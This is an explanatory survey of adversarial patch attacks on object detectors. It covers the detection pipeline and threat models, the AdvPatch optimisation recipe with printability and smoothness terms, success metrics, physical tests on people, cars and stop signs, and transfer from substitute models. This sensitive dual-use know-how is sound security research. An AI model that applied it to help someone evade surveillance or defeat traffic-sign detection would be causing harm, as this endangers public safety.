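# Adversarial patch attacks on object detectors and the role of model confidentiality

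## Object detectors, adversarial patches and degrees of access

An object detector is a computer-vision model that takes an image and returns boxes around the objects in it, each with a class, such as "person" or "stop sign", and a confidence score. Surveillance systems, driver-assistance systems and drones use them. An adversarial patch is a confined region of an image whose pixels an attacker has optimised to make a model err. It is usually a printed pattern that somebody holds, wears or sticks to an object. Some patches make a detector miss an object that people can still see. Others make it report objects that are not there, or assign the wrong class to a real one.

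The most direct way to compute a patch uses the detector's weights, the millions of numbers the model learned in training. Model confidentiality, keeping a model's architecture, weights and detailed outputs from attackers, therefore looks like a defence that takes little effort. How well it works depends on how a detector turns an image into boxes and on what an attacker lacks when the model is secret.

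### From image to boxes

YOLOv2, an older and much-studied detector, is a clear example of these steps. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) describe its output in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* before attacking it. The network processes the image in one pass and outputs a grid 32 times coarser than the input, so a 416 by 416 pixel image gives 13 by 13 cells. Each cell yields five candidate boxes, for a total of 845. Each candidate has a position, width, height, objectness score (the estimated probability that the box contains any object), and a score for each class the model can detect.

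Most of these candidates are useless, and the detector discards them in two steps. It first calculates a confidence score for each box. According to *The Translucent Patch*, by Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues, YOLO models calculate this score by combining the objectness score and the class score, and output a box only if the result exceeds a set confidence threshold. For example, a box with an objectness of 0.9 and a "person" score of 0.8 has a product of 0.72, well above a threshold of 0.4. If a patch lowers the objectness to 0.3, the product falls to 0.24 and the model discards the box.

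The remaining boxes include duplicates, because neighbouring cells often produce boxes around the same person. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes them. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box of the same class that overlaps it by more than a set limit, and repeats this with the next-highest-scoring box left. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If three heavily overlapping boxes on one pedestrian score 0.81, 0.74 and 0.62, NMS keeps only the first. It also keeps the box on a pedestrian across the street, because that box does not overlap the others.

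Because of duplicates, an attacker who wants to hide the first pedestrian must push every candidate box on that person below the threshold. If only the 0.81 box drops below it, nothing suppresses the 0.74 box, and the detector returns that one instead. Zolfi and colleagues give this as a reason why detectors are harder to attack than image classifiers, which return a single label for the whole picture.

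YOLOv2 is a one-stage detector, which predicts boxes and classes in a single pass. A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object, then classifies and refines each one. Transformer detectors, of which DETR was the first, output a fixed-size set of predictions. Their training matches each object to exactly one prediction, so they need no NMS. Later detectors combine features of these families. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a one-stage detector with two alternative outputs. One gives 8,400 candidates per image and relies on NMS, while the other gives at most 300 detections without it. Each of the 8,400 candidates has four box values and one score per class, but no separate objectness score. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that in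 models of this kind the class confidence serves as the objectness score. A hiding attack on them therefore has to lower the class confidence.

### Patches, faint noise and the physical attacker

Most early research on fooling neural networks used faint noise. The attacker alters pixels all over the image but keeps the change, by some measure of distance, below a limit low enough that people do not notice it. A patch covers only a small region, but the attacker can change the pixels there by any amount. People can see the patch, though few would know its purpose.

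Faint noise is practical for an attacker who can alter the image file before it reaches the model. Researchers have printed whole images with such noise, photographed the prints and still fooled a classifier, but an attacker cannot reprint the entire scene in front of a camera. He can control only objects within it, such as a coat, a sign or a sheet of cardboard. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, regard physical attacks as more worrying than digital ones because the attacker needs access only to the scene, not to the digital input. Thys and colleagues used a patch about 40 cm square, which a person held in front of the body.

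The pattern then has to work when printed, in changing light and at different distances. Bagley and colleagues showed patches on a screen in front of life-size cardboard figures, 2 to 9 metres from the camera. The effect tended to weaken with distance, though erratically.

Not every published patch meets the physical condition. DPatch, an early attack on detectors, altered a fixed block of pixels in the corner of the image. Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* that an attacker could not do this in the real world. Zolfi and colleagues instead put a translucent sticker on the camera lens. The sticker hides stop signs without anyone touching a sign, but the attacker must get access to the camera, for instance through its supply chain.

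Patch attacks can have different aims. A hiding attack makes the detector return no box for an object that is present. A creating attack, the term used in *DisPatch* (2025), produces a box for an object that is not there. A mislabelling attack leaves the box in place and changes its class. Nguyen and colleagues add a rarer attack that floods the NMS step with false boxes until the system becomes too slow for real-time use.

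In practice the goals overlap. When Thys and colleagues trained patches to lower the "person" score, the detector tended to switch to another class, and one patch came to resemble a teddy bear. Patches that lowered only the objectness score did not have this side effect, and they hid far more people. Most of the physical evidence also concerns hiding. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues lists three attacks with a physical version, and all three hide objects.

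### What an attacker may know

The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by criteria that include the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Control over an object's surface is a capability, separate from knowledge of the detector, which an attacker can acquire piece by piece.

| What the attacker may know | What the attacker can do with it |
|---|---|
| Architecture: the type and layout of the network | Choose a similar model to practise on |
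| Weights | Together with the architecture, run a private copy and compute how each pixel of a patch affects the scores |
| Training data | Train another model that may share the target's weaknesses |
| Output scores | See whether a small change to the patch helped, even while the box is still there |
| Bare decision: box or no box, alarm or no alarm | Find out whether a given patch works, and little more |
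| Defence: any filter or check around the detector, with its settings | Design a patch that gets past it |

Three labels summarise the first five rows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the architecture and the weights, and can therefore compute gradients, the derivatives that show which way to change each pixel. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture or the training data, but not the weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker also lacks the weights, and uses either the target's outputs or a substitute model, which the attacker does have and treats as a stand-in for the target.

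Papers define white-box and black-box access differently. Nguyen and colleagues include the training procedure and dataset in white-box knowledge, although computing gradients requires neither. They define a black-box attacker as one with no knowledge of the model, yet allow this attacker to submit images and read the resulting boxes and scores. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) also applies the term to attackers who see scores. Bagley and colleagues use it differently. They computed patches with full access to YOLOv2 and then tried them on seven other detectors, whose outputs they did not use in the design. The literature calls both an intruder who walks past a camera once and a customer who can send thousands of images to an online service and read the scores black-box attackers, although the intruder is in a much weaker position. Which attacker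 an operator should plan for is disputed.

The three labels do not separate knowledge of the detector from knowledge of the defence. An attacker may have all of a detector's weights but know nothing about the filter that cleans its input. Nguyen and colleagues classify as grey-box one study of defended models in which the attacker knows the defence network's architecture but not its parameters. Keeping the detector secret and keeping the defence secret are therefore separate protections. An experiment that gives the attacker the detector but not the defence tests only the secrecy of the defence, even if the attack is described as white-box.

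### Counting successes

Suppose that 100 people appear in a set of test images. Without any patch, the detector returns 93 boxes labeled "person", of which 89 are correct, meaning that each overlaps a real person with an IoU of at least 0.5. Its recall, the share of people it finds, is 89%, and its precision, the share of its boxes that are correct, is about 96%. Lowering the confidence threshold lets more boxes through, which raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision (AP) summarizes this trade-off as the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold varies. An AP of 100% means that the detector finds every real person with higher confidence than any false alarm.

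Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the AP values for several classes, as in *Patch of Invisibility* (2023). Nguyen and colleagues instead use AP for the average over classes, and mAP only for a further average over several IoU limits.

Now everyone holds a patch and the detector finds only 30 of the 100. If no lower threshold recovers the others, the curve stops at a recall of 30%, and AP cannot exceed 30%. But a patch can also hide people without lowering AP. If it lowers every person's score from 0.9 to 0.3, and no false box scores above 0.3, a system with a threshold of 0.4 misses everyone. AP does not change, provided the evaluator keeps low-scoring boxes, because it depends only on the order of the scores. The count of missed people is therefore more useful to an operator with a fixed threshold.

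Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the detector misses the person, so it depends on which attempts are counted. With the patch, the detector missed 70 of the 100 people, a rate of 70%. But it missed 11 people even without the patch. If the 30 people it still detected were all among the 89 it detected without the patch, then the patch hid 59 of those 89, a rate of 66%.

Even this overstates the attack's effect, since any board in front of a person's chest also hides the chest. Careful evaluators therefore repeat the test with a patch of the same size in plain grey, plain white or random noise. If the detector finds 80 people with grey patches and 30 with the optimised pattern, the pattern accounts for 50 losses out of 80, or 62.5%. If it finds only 45 with grey patches, the pattern accounts for 15 out of 45, or 33%, although the headline figure is 70 missed people in both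 cases.

Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) compared detectors with vision-language models (VLMs) in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness in the Edge VLM*. They use this last calculation and call it the conditional attack success rate. They prefer it to subtracting one failure rate from the other, which understates the patch's effect when the grey square alone causes many failures. In the second example, subtraction would credit the pattern with only 15 points. The drawback is that each model's rate comes from a different set of images. With white-box patches pasted in digitally, they measured rates of 78.3% for the detector YOLO11s, 65.3% for YOLO26s and 61.9% for the transformer RT-DETRv2. In most of these failures the detector returned no box at all, and in the rest it put the box in the wrong place.

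Older experiments show how much the control can matter. Thys and colleagues measured recall for people at a threshold of 0.4. Adhikari and colleagues measured AP for aeroplanes seen from above, with a large patch (a fifth of the width and height of the plane's bounding box) and a small one (a tenth). Bagley and colleagues measured AP for people, using the patch design of Thys and colleagues.

| Test | Random-noise patch | Adversarial patch |
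|---|---|---|
| People, YOLOv2, recall | 87.14% | 26.46% |
| Aeroplanes, YOLOv2, large patch, AP | 52.3% | 5.6% |
| Aeroplanes, YOLOv2, small patch, AP | 94.0% | 37.8% |
| People, YOLOv2, AP | 92.23% | 24.97% |
| People, DETR, patch computed on YOLOv2, AP | 77.68% | 51.22% |

The score without a patch is 100% in every row because all three groups took the detector's own output on clean images as the correct answer. Noise of the same size as the large aeroplane patch already halves the AP, so covering alone explains much of that patch's effect. Beyond the effect of covering, the small patch lowers AP by 56 points and the large one by 47. The DETR row is the most relevant to secrecy because the attacker did not have the target's weights. AP falls by 49 points in that row, and random noise accounts for 22 of them.

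A crude obstruction can hide more of its target than an optimised pattern. In tests by Zolfi and colleagues, an optimised sticker on the camera lens hid 42.27% of stop signs, a random sticker hid 20.57%, and a plain red film hid 93.3%. However, the red film also hid 82.7% of the other objects, which would reveal the attack, while the optimised sticker hid 21.54% of them.

Comparing an adversarial patch with random noise or flat colour may not rule out that any busy, colourful pattern would work, because noise and flat colour also differ from the patch in texture. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019) tested this with printed posters, including its own patch held upside down. The upside-down patch had the same colours and shapes but performed poorly. The paper concluded that the patches exploit specialised behaviour the detector has learned, not a general weakness for patterns of that kind.

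## How a patch is computed from a detector's weights

To exploit what a particular detector has learned, an attacker must find a pattern that triggers the error. Even a patch of 300 by 300 pixels has 270,000 colour values to set, and random guessing will almost never produce a useful combination. With the weights, the attacker can calculate in a single pass how to change all of them. Engineers use the same calculation to adjust a detector's weights during training, but the attacker uses it to adjust part of the image instead.

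### The algorithm

Thys and colleagues set out the procedure in 2019 for people and YOLOv2. Later attack papers still use their version as a baseline, usually under the name AdvPatch. The attacker

1. collects images of people and runs the detector on them, so that its own boxes show where the people are and nobody has to label the images by hand;
2. fills a square patch with random colours;
3. pastes the patch onto every person, at a fixed position relative to the box, after randomly changing its size, rotation, brightness and contrast and adding some noise;
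4. runs the detector on the patched images and takes the highest person score in each;
5. computes the gradient of that score with respect to the patch pixels;
6. changes each pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the score;
7. goes back to step 3 with new images and new random changes, and stops when the score no longer falls.

Step 5 requires the detector's weights. A detector is a long chain of simple operations, most of which multiply their inputs by learned numbers (the weights) and add the results. Backpropagation works through this chain in reverse. It computes how strongly the person score depends on the values in the last layer, then how strongly those values depend on the layer before, and so on back to the image. It then continues back through the pasting and the random rotation to the patch. Thys and colleagues note that this works only if the attacker can compute a gradient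 for every operation along the way, including the random changes.

Taking the highest score deals with the duplicate boxes, because once the best box on a pedestrian falls below the second-best, the second-best becomes the target. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead averages the scores of all person boxes above a threshold. It also penalises boxes that fit the real person well, and adds a term on the overlaps among the highest-scoring boxes, which is meant to disrupt non-maximum suppression. Removing any one of the three terms weakened the attack.

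The update in step 6 has several versions. Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024), in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, attacked YOLOv3 with faint noise and used only the sign of each derivative. This moves every pixel by the same small step, in whichever direction lowers the loss. Thys and colleagues used Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the step size for each pixel.

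### The objective

If the attacker minimised only the person score, the patch might look like coloured static, in hues that no printer can reproduce. Thys and colleagues therefore add two penalties and minimise the sum:

L(P) = mean of D(x, t, P) + α · NPS(P) + β · TV(P)

P is the patch. D is the detection loss, which is the highest person score in image x after the attacker pastes in P with the random changes t. The mean is over both the images and the random changes. The coefficients α and β weight the penalties.

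The non-printability score (NPS) measures how far the patch's colours are from those a printer can produce. It is the sum, over all pixels, of the distance between the pixel's colour and the nearest colour in a list of printable ones. For example, with red, green and blue each on a scale from 0 to 1, a pure green pixel is (0, 1, 0). If the nearest printable colour is (0.1, 0.8, 0.2), the pixel adds 0.3 to the score.

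Total variation (TV) measures how abruptly the colours change between neighbouring pixels. Each pixel contributes the square root of the sum of its squared differences from the pixel beside it and the pixel below. Differences of 0.3 and 0.4 contribute 0.5, and a pixel in a uniform area contributes nothing. The penalty matters because a camera a few metres away blends neighbouring pixels. If the attack needs one pixel to be lighter and its neighbour darker, blending cancels both changes. Larger areas of similar colour are better preserved.

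Attackers choose the coefficients by experiment. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) sets α to 0.01 and β to 2.5. The penalties are meant to make a patch print better, and they do not always weaken it on screen. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests its attack digitally without the smoothness term. The patch was clearly weaker against Faster R-CNN, whose mAP under attack rose from 29.27% to 37.81%. Removing the term made little difference against YOLOv5 and SSD, another one-stage detector.

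### Averaging over transformations

Averaging over random changes, such as tilting the patch, makes the patch usable outside the computer. This technique is known as expectation over transformation. If darkening a certain pixel lowers the person score by 0.04 when the patch is upright but raises it by 0.06 when the patch is tilted, the change raises the score on average, so the optimiser avoids it. If darkening another pixel lowers the score by 0.02 in both positions, the optimiser keeps that change, even though it is less effective in the upright view. The finished patch is therefore usually not the best one for any single view. In practice, the attacker draws one random change for each pasted patch in each round, and the mean is approximated over many rounds.

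The choice of which changes to include is a matter of judgement. Thys and colleagues rotated the patch by up to 20 degrees in each direction. They also noted that an attacker could use footage of the site he plans to enter instead of a general dataset, and presumed that this would work better.

Woo and Lee tested whether training a patch with simulated weather makes it more effective. They attacked a YOLOv3 model trained to find cars from above, and trained some patches with snow, rain, fog and other effects. On unaltered test images, a patch on the car's roof reduced the objectness score by an average of 72.59% without weather training and 53.76% with it. Based on this measure, they concluded that weather training does not help. Measured by mAP, however, the weather-trained patch was more effective in all six comparisons. For the roof patch, for example, the detector's mAP was 4.10% with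 weather training and 5.98% without it.

### A toy example with right and random signs

To see why exact gradients are useful, suppose a detector has one candidate box on a person, with a logit of 2.1. The logit is the raw score that the detector converts to a confidence between 0 and 1, and 2.1 corresponds to a confidence of 0.89. The confidence threshold is 0.25, which corresponds to a logit of about −1.1, so the attacker has to lower the logit by about 3.2 to hide the person.

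The patch has 128 pixels. Changing a pixel by the largest permitted amount moves the logit by 0.025, up or down depending on the direction of the change. The score is linear, so these contributions add up.

An attacker with the weights knows which way to change each pixel, so all 128 changes lower the logit. Together they lower it by 128 × 0.025 = 3.2, exactly enough to reach the threshold. An attacker without any information has to pick the directions at random. About half the changes then lower the logit and half raise it, so most of the effect cancels. The logit typically moves by √128 × 0.025 ≈ 0.28, and even if it moves down, the confidence only falls from 0.89 to 0.86.

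Both attackers change the same number of pixels by the same amount, so the difference comes entirely from knowing the signs. The chance of guessing all 128 signs correctly is one in 2<sup>128</sup>. The guesser's typical effect grows only with the square root of the number of pixels, so he would need 16,384 pixels, the square of 128, to move the person's score by a typical 3.2, and half the time the score would go up.

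Because a real detector is not linear, the right direction to change one pixel depends on the current values of the others, and the gradient describes only the effect of small changes. The attacker therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient each time. Pixels also differ greatly in their influence, so the sizes of the gradient's entries are useful as well as their signs.

### What each kind of knowledge contributes

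An attacker who has the weights and the architecture can compute exact gradients and also test patches on his own copy of the detector. He can photograph a printed patch, run the photographs through the copy, and print a better patch before he goes near the real camera.

An attacker who knows only a detector's architecture cannot compute its exact gradients, because they depend on the learned weights as well as the order of operations. If he knows that the target is a YOLOv5, he can train his own YOLOv5 and compute exact gradients for that model, but they are only partly correct for the target. If he can see the target's scores, he can estimate its gradients, but this takes many queries, while backpropagation through the target's weights takes one pass.

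An attack's label does not always match the access the attacker had. Yan and colleagues got their lowest scores for current detectors with patches computed on the same model they then attacked. Those results are white-box, although they describe their attacker as black-box, with no knowledge of the target's architecture, parameters or training data.

### White-box results since 2019

Thys and colleagues trained and tested their patches on INRIA, a dataset of pedestrians, because it mostly shows people at full length. In more varied datasets a "person" may be a single visible hand, with no consistent place for a patch. They tried three detection losses, all computed with the same exact gradients, and counted how many people YOLOv2 still found:

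| Patch on YOLOv2 | Recall for people |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 87.14% |
| Lowers the class score only | 77.58% |
| Lowers the product of class and objectness | 39.31% |
| Lowers objectness only | 26.46% |

The class-score patch did less than ten points better than noise, so an attacker with full access to the weights can still produce a weak patch by lowering the wrong score. When the best patch failed to hide someone, it was usually off-centre, whereas in training it had always been in the centre of the person.

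Results from 2025 and 2026 show that more recent detectors are also vulnerable. In *PBCAT* (2025), a paper on training more robust detectors, Li, Zhu and colleagues applied the 2019 attack to undefended models. Yan and colleagues tested their own patch on YOLOv8, YOLOv9 and Faster R-CNN. *Adversarial Patch Attack for Ship Detection via Localized Augmentation* (2025) covers ships in overhead images, and Woo and Lee cover cars. All the figures below are for digital patches computed on the detector under attack.

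| Target and detector | AP or mAP, no patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, Faster R-CNN (2019 attack) | 96.2% | – | 37.3% |
| People, FCOS, a one-stage detector (2019 attack) | – | – | 53.9% |
| People, DN-DETR, a transformer (2019 attack) | – | – | 2.4% |
| People, YOLOv8 | 100% | – | 7.42% |
| People, YOLOv9 | 100% | – | 6.95% |
| People, Faster R-CNN (attack of Yan and colleagues) | 100% | – | 28.40% |
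| Ships, YOLOv5-M | 99.0% | 92.7% | 38.5% |
| Cars from above, YOLOv3, patch on roof | 56.22% | 20.01% | 5.98% |

The 100% entries arise because Yan and colleagues, like Thys and colleagues, scored the detector against its own clean output.

Newer attacks have improved on the 2019 method. When Yan and colleagues tested that method, it got 16.24% on YOLOv8 and 15.78% on YOLOv9, about twice the figures for their own, stronger attack. No family of detectors is safe by design. The score of DN-DETR, a transformer, fell almost to zero, although another transformer, RT-DETRv2, resisted white-box patches better than YOLO11s in tests by Liang and colleagues. Covering more area also strengthens the attack. When Li and colleagues rendered people in full outfits with an optimised texture, the AP of Faster R-CNN fell from 86.4% to below 1%.

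The random-patch column shows how much of a result is due to the weights. For ships, a random patch lowered the detector's score by about 6 points and the optimised one by about 60. For cars, a random patch on the roof lowered it by 36 points and the optimised one by 50. By this measure, most of the drop for cars came from covering the roof, although Woo and Lee attribute it mainly to the optimised pattern. The pattern mattered more when they placed the patches on the ground on both sides of the car, where random patches lowered the score by 17 points and optimised ones by 45.

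Results from different papers may not be directly comparable, even for the same attack. The 2019 design reduced YOLOv2's AP to 5.66% in tests by Yan and colleagues and to 24.97% in tests by Bagley and colleagues.

### What is lost between computer and print

White-box results on screen are close to a best case for the attacker. Li and colleagues observe that patches usually succeed less often in the physical world than in digital tests, because printing is imperfect and lighting varies. To work in print, a patch must therefore lower the logit on screen by more than is needed to reach the threshold. In the toy example, the attacker had just enough pixels to reach it. If a quarter of them lost their effect in print, the logit would fall by only 2.4, the confidence would stay at 0.43, and the detector would still report the person.

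The two penalties in the objective reduce these losses but cannot be used to predict whether a patch will work. *AdvScene* (2026) points out that a patch is fixed once it is in place. Its effect then depends on what the camera records, which changes with the camera's path, the target's pose and the distance.

Woo and Lee tested their printed patches on the same detector they had used to compute them, so any loss of effectiveness is due to the physical world and not to a change of model. They printed a roof patch of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres and strips 3.2 metres long to lay around the car, and filmed from a height of about 40 metres. They divided the average objectness score with the patch by the average without it, so a lower ratio means a stronger attack.

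On screen, the strips removed 85.51% of the score on average, against 72.59% for the roof patch. In print, the roof patch did better than the strips. It left between 20% and 34% of the score, close to the 27% it left on screen, while the strips left 43% in one test and 75% in another. Woo and Lee attribute this to the roof patch being more consistently visible. But in a car park filmed by a drone from 60 metres, roof patches in direct sun left 51% and 75% of the score, against 21% for one in the shade. If a car normally scores 0.9, a detector with a threshold of 0.25 would miss it when 20% of the score is left (0.18) but still report it when 75% is left (0.68).

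#### Stop signs and a small vehicle

In *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026) tested printed patches with the front camera of a Quanser QCar, a small research vehicle. They made the patches "naturalistic" by adjusting the input of an image generator instead of changing pixels directly, so that each patch kept some resemblance to a peacock, a dog or a bear while the detection loss fell. They computed the patches on YOLOv5m and ran the smaller YOLOv5n on the vehicle. Both models were trained on the same data, so this was a grey-box attack with a very similar substitute model.

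The vehicle and the sign stood still. For each combination of patch, size, position on the sign and distance, the group recorded the stop-sign confidence for 15 seconds. Plain white and black squares of the same sizes served as controls. The tests did not vary the viewing angle. The table gives the change in confidence for the largest patches, which covered about 14% of the image at the closest distance.

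| Distance | Confidence, no patch | White | Black | Peacock | Dog | Bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m | 0.78 | −0.270 | −0.232 | −0.359 | −0.323 | −0.358 |
| 0.38 m | 0.71 | −0.243 | −0.264 | −0.293 | −0.307 | −0.301 |
| 0.45 m | 0.85 | −0.132 | −0.079 | −0.035 | −0.147 | −0.142 |
| 0.60 m | 0.79 | −0.060 | −0.146 | −0.092 | −0.041 | −0.106 |
| 0.90 m | 0.90 | −0.088 | −0.019 | −0.013 | −0.010 | −0.004 |

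At 0.30 metres the optimised patches lowered the confidence by about a third of a point, and a blank white square lowered it by three quarters of that amount. At 0.60 metres the black square lowered it more than all three, and at 0.90 metres the optimised patches had almost no effect. The lowest average confidence for any combination of patch, size and distance was 0.40, so a system with a threshold of 0.25 would on average still have reported the sign.

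The effect of the pattern itself is clearest with the smallest patches. At 0.30 metres, small white and black squares did not lower the confidence, while the optimised patches lowered it by 0.13 to 0.22. At 0.38 metres that effect was almost gone. It is uncertain how much printing weakened the patches, since they were also used against a model other than the one they were computed from.

#### A full-size car

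In the 2026 preprint *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, which has not been peer reviewed, Di, Cai and colleagues covered a Peugeot 307 in matte film printed with an optimised texture. They faced the car north, south, east and west, and took pictures while walking around it at close and far range and from a rooftop about two storeys up. The set has 394 images of the car with and without the texture. The detectors' confidence threshold was 0.25. They compared the results with those from a computer simulation and a scale model of about 1:24. The table shows the share of cars each detector missed without and with the texture.

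| Detector | Simulation | Scale model | Real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 28.78% → 59.50% | 31.56% → 19.84% | 3.87% → 17.00% |
| YOLOv8 | 29.20% → 63.20% | 39.66% → 47.29% | 4.66% → 10.50% |
| RT-DETR | 13.09% → 63.27% | 32.78% → 62.78% | 0.00% → 2.50% |

The texture raised YOLOv5's miss rate by 31 percentage points in the simulation and by 13 on the real car. RT-DETR's miss rate rose by 50 points in the simulation but only 2.5 on the real car. SSD and Faster R-CNN, which are not in the table, missed the real car slightly less often with the texture than without it. The group photographed the car with and without the texture about a week apart, so changes in weather and light may explain differences this small.

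Printing is only one reason for the gap. Di and colleagues had optimised the texture against YOLOv3 for a different car, then stretched it to fit the Peugeot and enlarged it with software that fills in missing detail. Each step may have damaged the pattern. The windows, wheels and headlights remained uncovered, which gave the detectors something to recognise. The simulated cars were also harder to detect even without the texture. The YOLO models missed more than a quarter of them, so many others probably needed only a small drop in confidence to fall below the detection threshold.

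Light and angle also changed the outcome. In 200 pictures taken from late afternoon to twilight, YOLOv5 missed 7.6% of the camouflaged cars, less than half the daytime rate. Di and colleagues suggest that the camera did not capture the fine texture in weak light, which left the detectors with the car's outline. In pictures taken by a drone overhead, the textured roof filled most of the view and the wheels were hidden. From this angle, YOLOv5 labelled the car a snowboard, and DETR labelled it a mobile phone. There were only 26 drone pictures, and the preprint gives no miss rate for them.

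#### Distance and angle for people

Patches worn by people have mostly been tested at short distances. Yan and colleagues printed patches 24 cm square and tested them at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, with the wearer facing the camera or turned 30 degrees to either side, 20 times for each combination. The patches worked best at 1 to 1.5 metres and when the wearer faced the camera. The group counts 1.5 metres as far range, although most surveillance cameras are much farther from the people they film.

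Bagley and colleagues tested cardboard figures at distances of up to 9 metres. At longer range, the detector also became worse at finding figures with a random patch or no patch. An evaluator who compares a distant patched figure with a nearby plain one will therefore credit the patch with misses that distance alone would have caused.

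## Patches trained on substitute models

An attacker without the target's weights can run the same algorithm on a substitute model and use the resulting patch against the target. The patch transfers if it works on the target. If the target runs on published weights, the attacker doesn't need a substitute. Otherwise, transfer is attractive because it requires no contact with the target before the attack. *T-SEA* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) points out that frequent queries to a target may expose an attacker.

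### A gradient that is partly right

In the toy example, an attacker with the weights changed 128 pixels in the right direction, each worth 0.025, and so lowered the person's logit by the 3.2 needed to hide the person. Suppose that he now computes the directions on a substitute, and that they are right for the target in 60% of cases. About 77 changes then lower the logit and 51 raise it. The average reduction is

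128 × (0.60 − 0.40) × 0.025 = 0.64

The confidence falls from 0.89 to 0.81, and the detector still reports the person. To lower the logit by 3.2 on average, the attacker needs 640 pixels, five times as many as he would need if he had the model's weights. That is still far fewer than the 16,384 he would need if he guessed, and unlike someone guessing, he can expect the score to go down.

An attacker who gets a share p of the directions right needs 128 / (2p − 1) pixels. That is 256 pixels when p is 75% and 1,280 when p is 55%, and the number grows without limit as p approaches 50%. A patch on a person's chest cannot grow fivefold, so the attacker has to raise p instead.

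An attacker can use several substitute models. If three models are each right for 60% of the pixels and make their errors independently, a majority vote is right for 64.8%. The average reduction rises to 0.95, and the attacker needs about 430 pixels. Real detectors share many errors, so a third model similar to the first two helps less than this.

### Why detectors share weaknesses

Different developers often train their detectors on the same images. In *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2024) attacked 28 detectors, all with weights trained on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. They cite an experiment by Staff and colleagues on detectors with separate training sets, which suggested that attacks transfer better when two models share more training data. That experiment used faint noise rather than patches.

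Different detectors can also share a backbone, the part of the network that turns an image into features, such as textures and shapes, from which later layers predict boxes. Developers reuse a few popular backbones. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* tested patches on versions of Faster R-CNN, Mask R-CNN, RetinaNet and FCOS that all had the backbone ResNet-50. The patches also worked on versions with larger backbones, so the backbones do not have to be identical.

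Even detectors with different parts may learn similar features. In the same paper, a patch trained to hide people also hid other objects. It lowered the AP for buses to 13.5%, compared with 26.9% for a grey patch, and the AP for dogs to 2.3%, compared with 7.4%. The paper suggests this is because people appear alongside most other classes in photographs.

Bayer and colleagues found that all of their detectors seemed sensitive to a plain patch of medium grey, a weakness that an attacker could exploit without computing anything. The researchers suspect that this is a side effect of training, because developers often use this grey to pad training images and fill gaps between them.

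Transfer is much weaker when the substitute performs a different task. Liu, Yang and colleagues showed in *DPATCH* (2018) that a well-known patch, which made image classifiers label any object a "toaster", did not disturb Faster R-CNN. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) reports a similar result for patches not optimised for detection, which lowered the mAP of Faster R-CNN only from 36.88% to 33.62%. Adding noise to the images as well lowered it to 20.89%, but the comparison does not include noise without a patch.

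### Early transfer results

DPatch, which Liu and colleagues designed for detectors, transferred almost perfectly. For one version, the group trained a 40-by-40-pixel pattern until the detector reported the patch as the only object in the scene. A patch computed on YOLO lowered the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 75.10% to 1.72%, and one computed on Faster R-CNN lowered YOLO's from 65.70% to 0.02%. Patches computed on the target itself sometimes did no better. On Faster R-CNN, they left an mAP between 0.98% and 2.90%, although the text gives the second figure as 0.

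Both detectors were trained on the same dataset, Pascal VOC 2007, and the tables with these figures include no results for a plain patch as a comparison. Liu and colleagues call DPatch a black-box attack, which fits the transfer tests, while the later *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* lists it as white-box, which fits how the patches were computed.

*Making an Invisibility Cloak* added the missing controls a year later. It also used new copies of several detectors, trained from scratch with the same architecture but different weights. The table gives the AP for people in COCO images. "Faster R-CNN" is a version with a ResNet-50 backbone and a feature pyramid, which combines features at several scales.

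| Patch | YOLOv2 | YOLOv2, retrained | YOLOv3 | YOLOv3, retrained | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 62.7% | 81.6% | 74.5% | 82.2% |
| Plain grey | 48.0% | 47.1% | 65.6% | 57.5% | 50.0% |
| From YOLOv2 | 10.7% | 7.5% | 18.1% | 25.7% | 21.5% |
| From YOLOv3 | 20.0% | 15.9% | 17.8% | 36.1% | 31.5% |
| From Faster R-CNN | 22.6% | 12.9% | 40.2% | 40.3% | 23.5% |
| From YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN together | 17.5% | 11.3% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 23.2% |

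The retrained columns are the closest test of keeping only the weights secret, because an attacker who knows the architecture and the training data could train such a copy. This secrecy gave no protection for YOLOv2, since the patch worked slightly better on the retrained model than on the original. It gave some protection for YOLOv3, where the patch lowered AP by 48 points more than plain grey did on the original model, but by only 21 points more on the retrained one.

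Transfer was also lopsided. The YOLOv2 patch did more damage to Faster R-CNN than Faster R-CNN's own patch did, while the Faster R-CNN patch was much weaker on YOLOv3. Training a patch on both models did not solve this. On YOLOv3, the joint patch left 39.0%, compared with 18.1% for the YOLOv2 patch.

Printing reduced these effects. In 630 photographs of people with and without posters, taken at 15 locations, the same Faster R-CNN model was only slightly worse at finding people who held an adversarial poster. Sweatshirts printed with the YOLOv2 pattern hid the wearer from YOLOv2 about half the time, but the pattern did not transfer well to other detectors.

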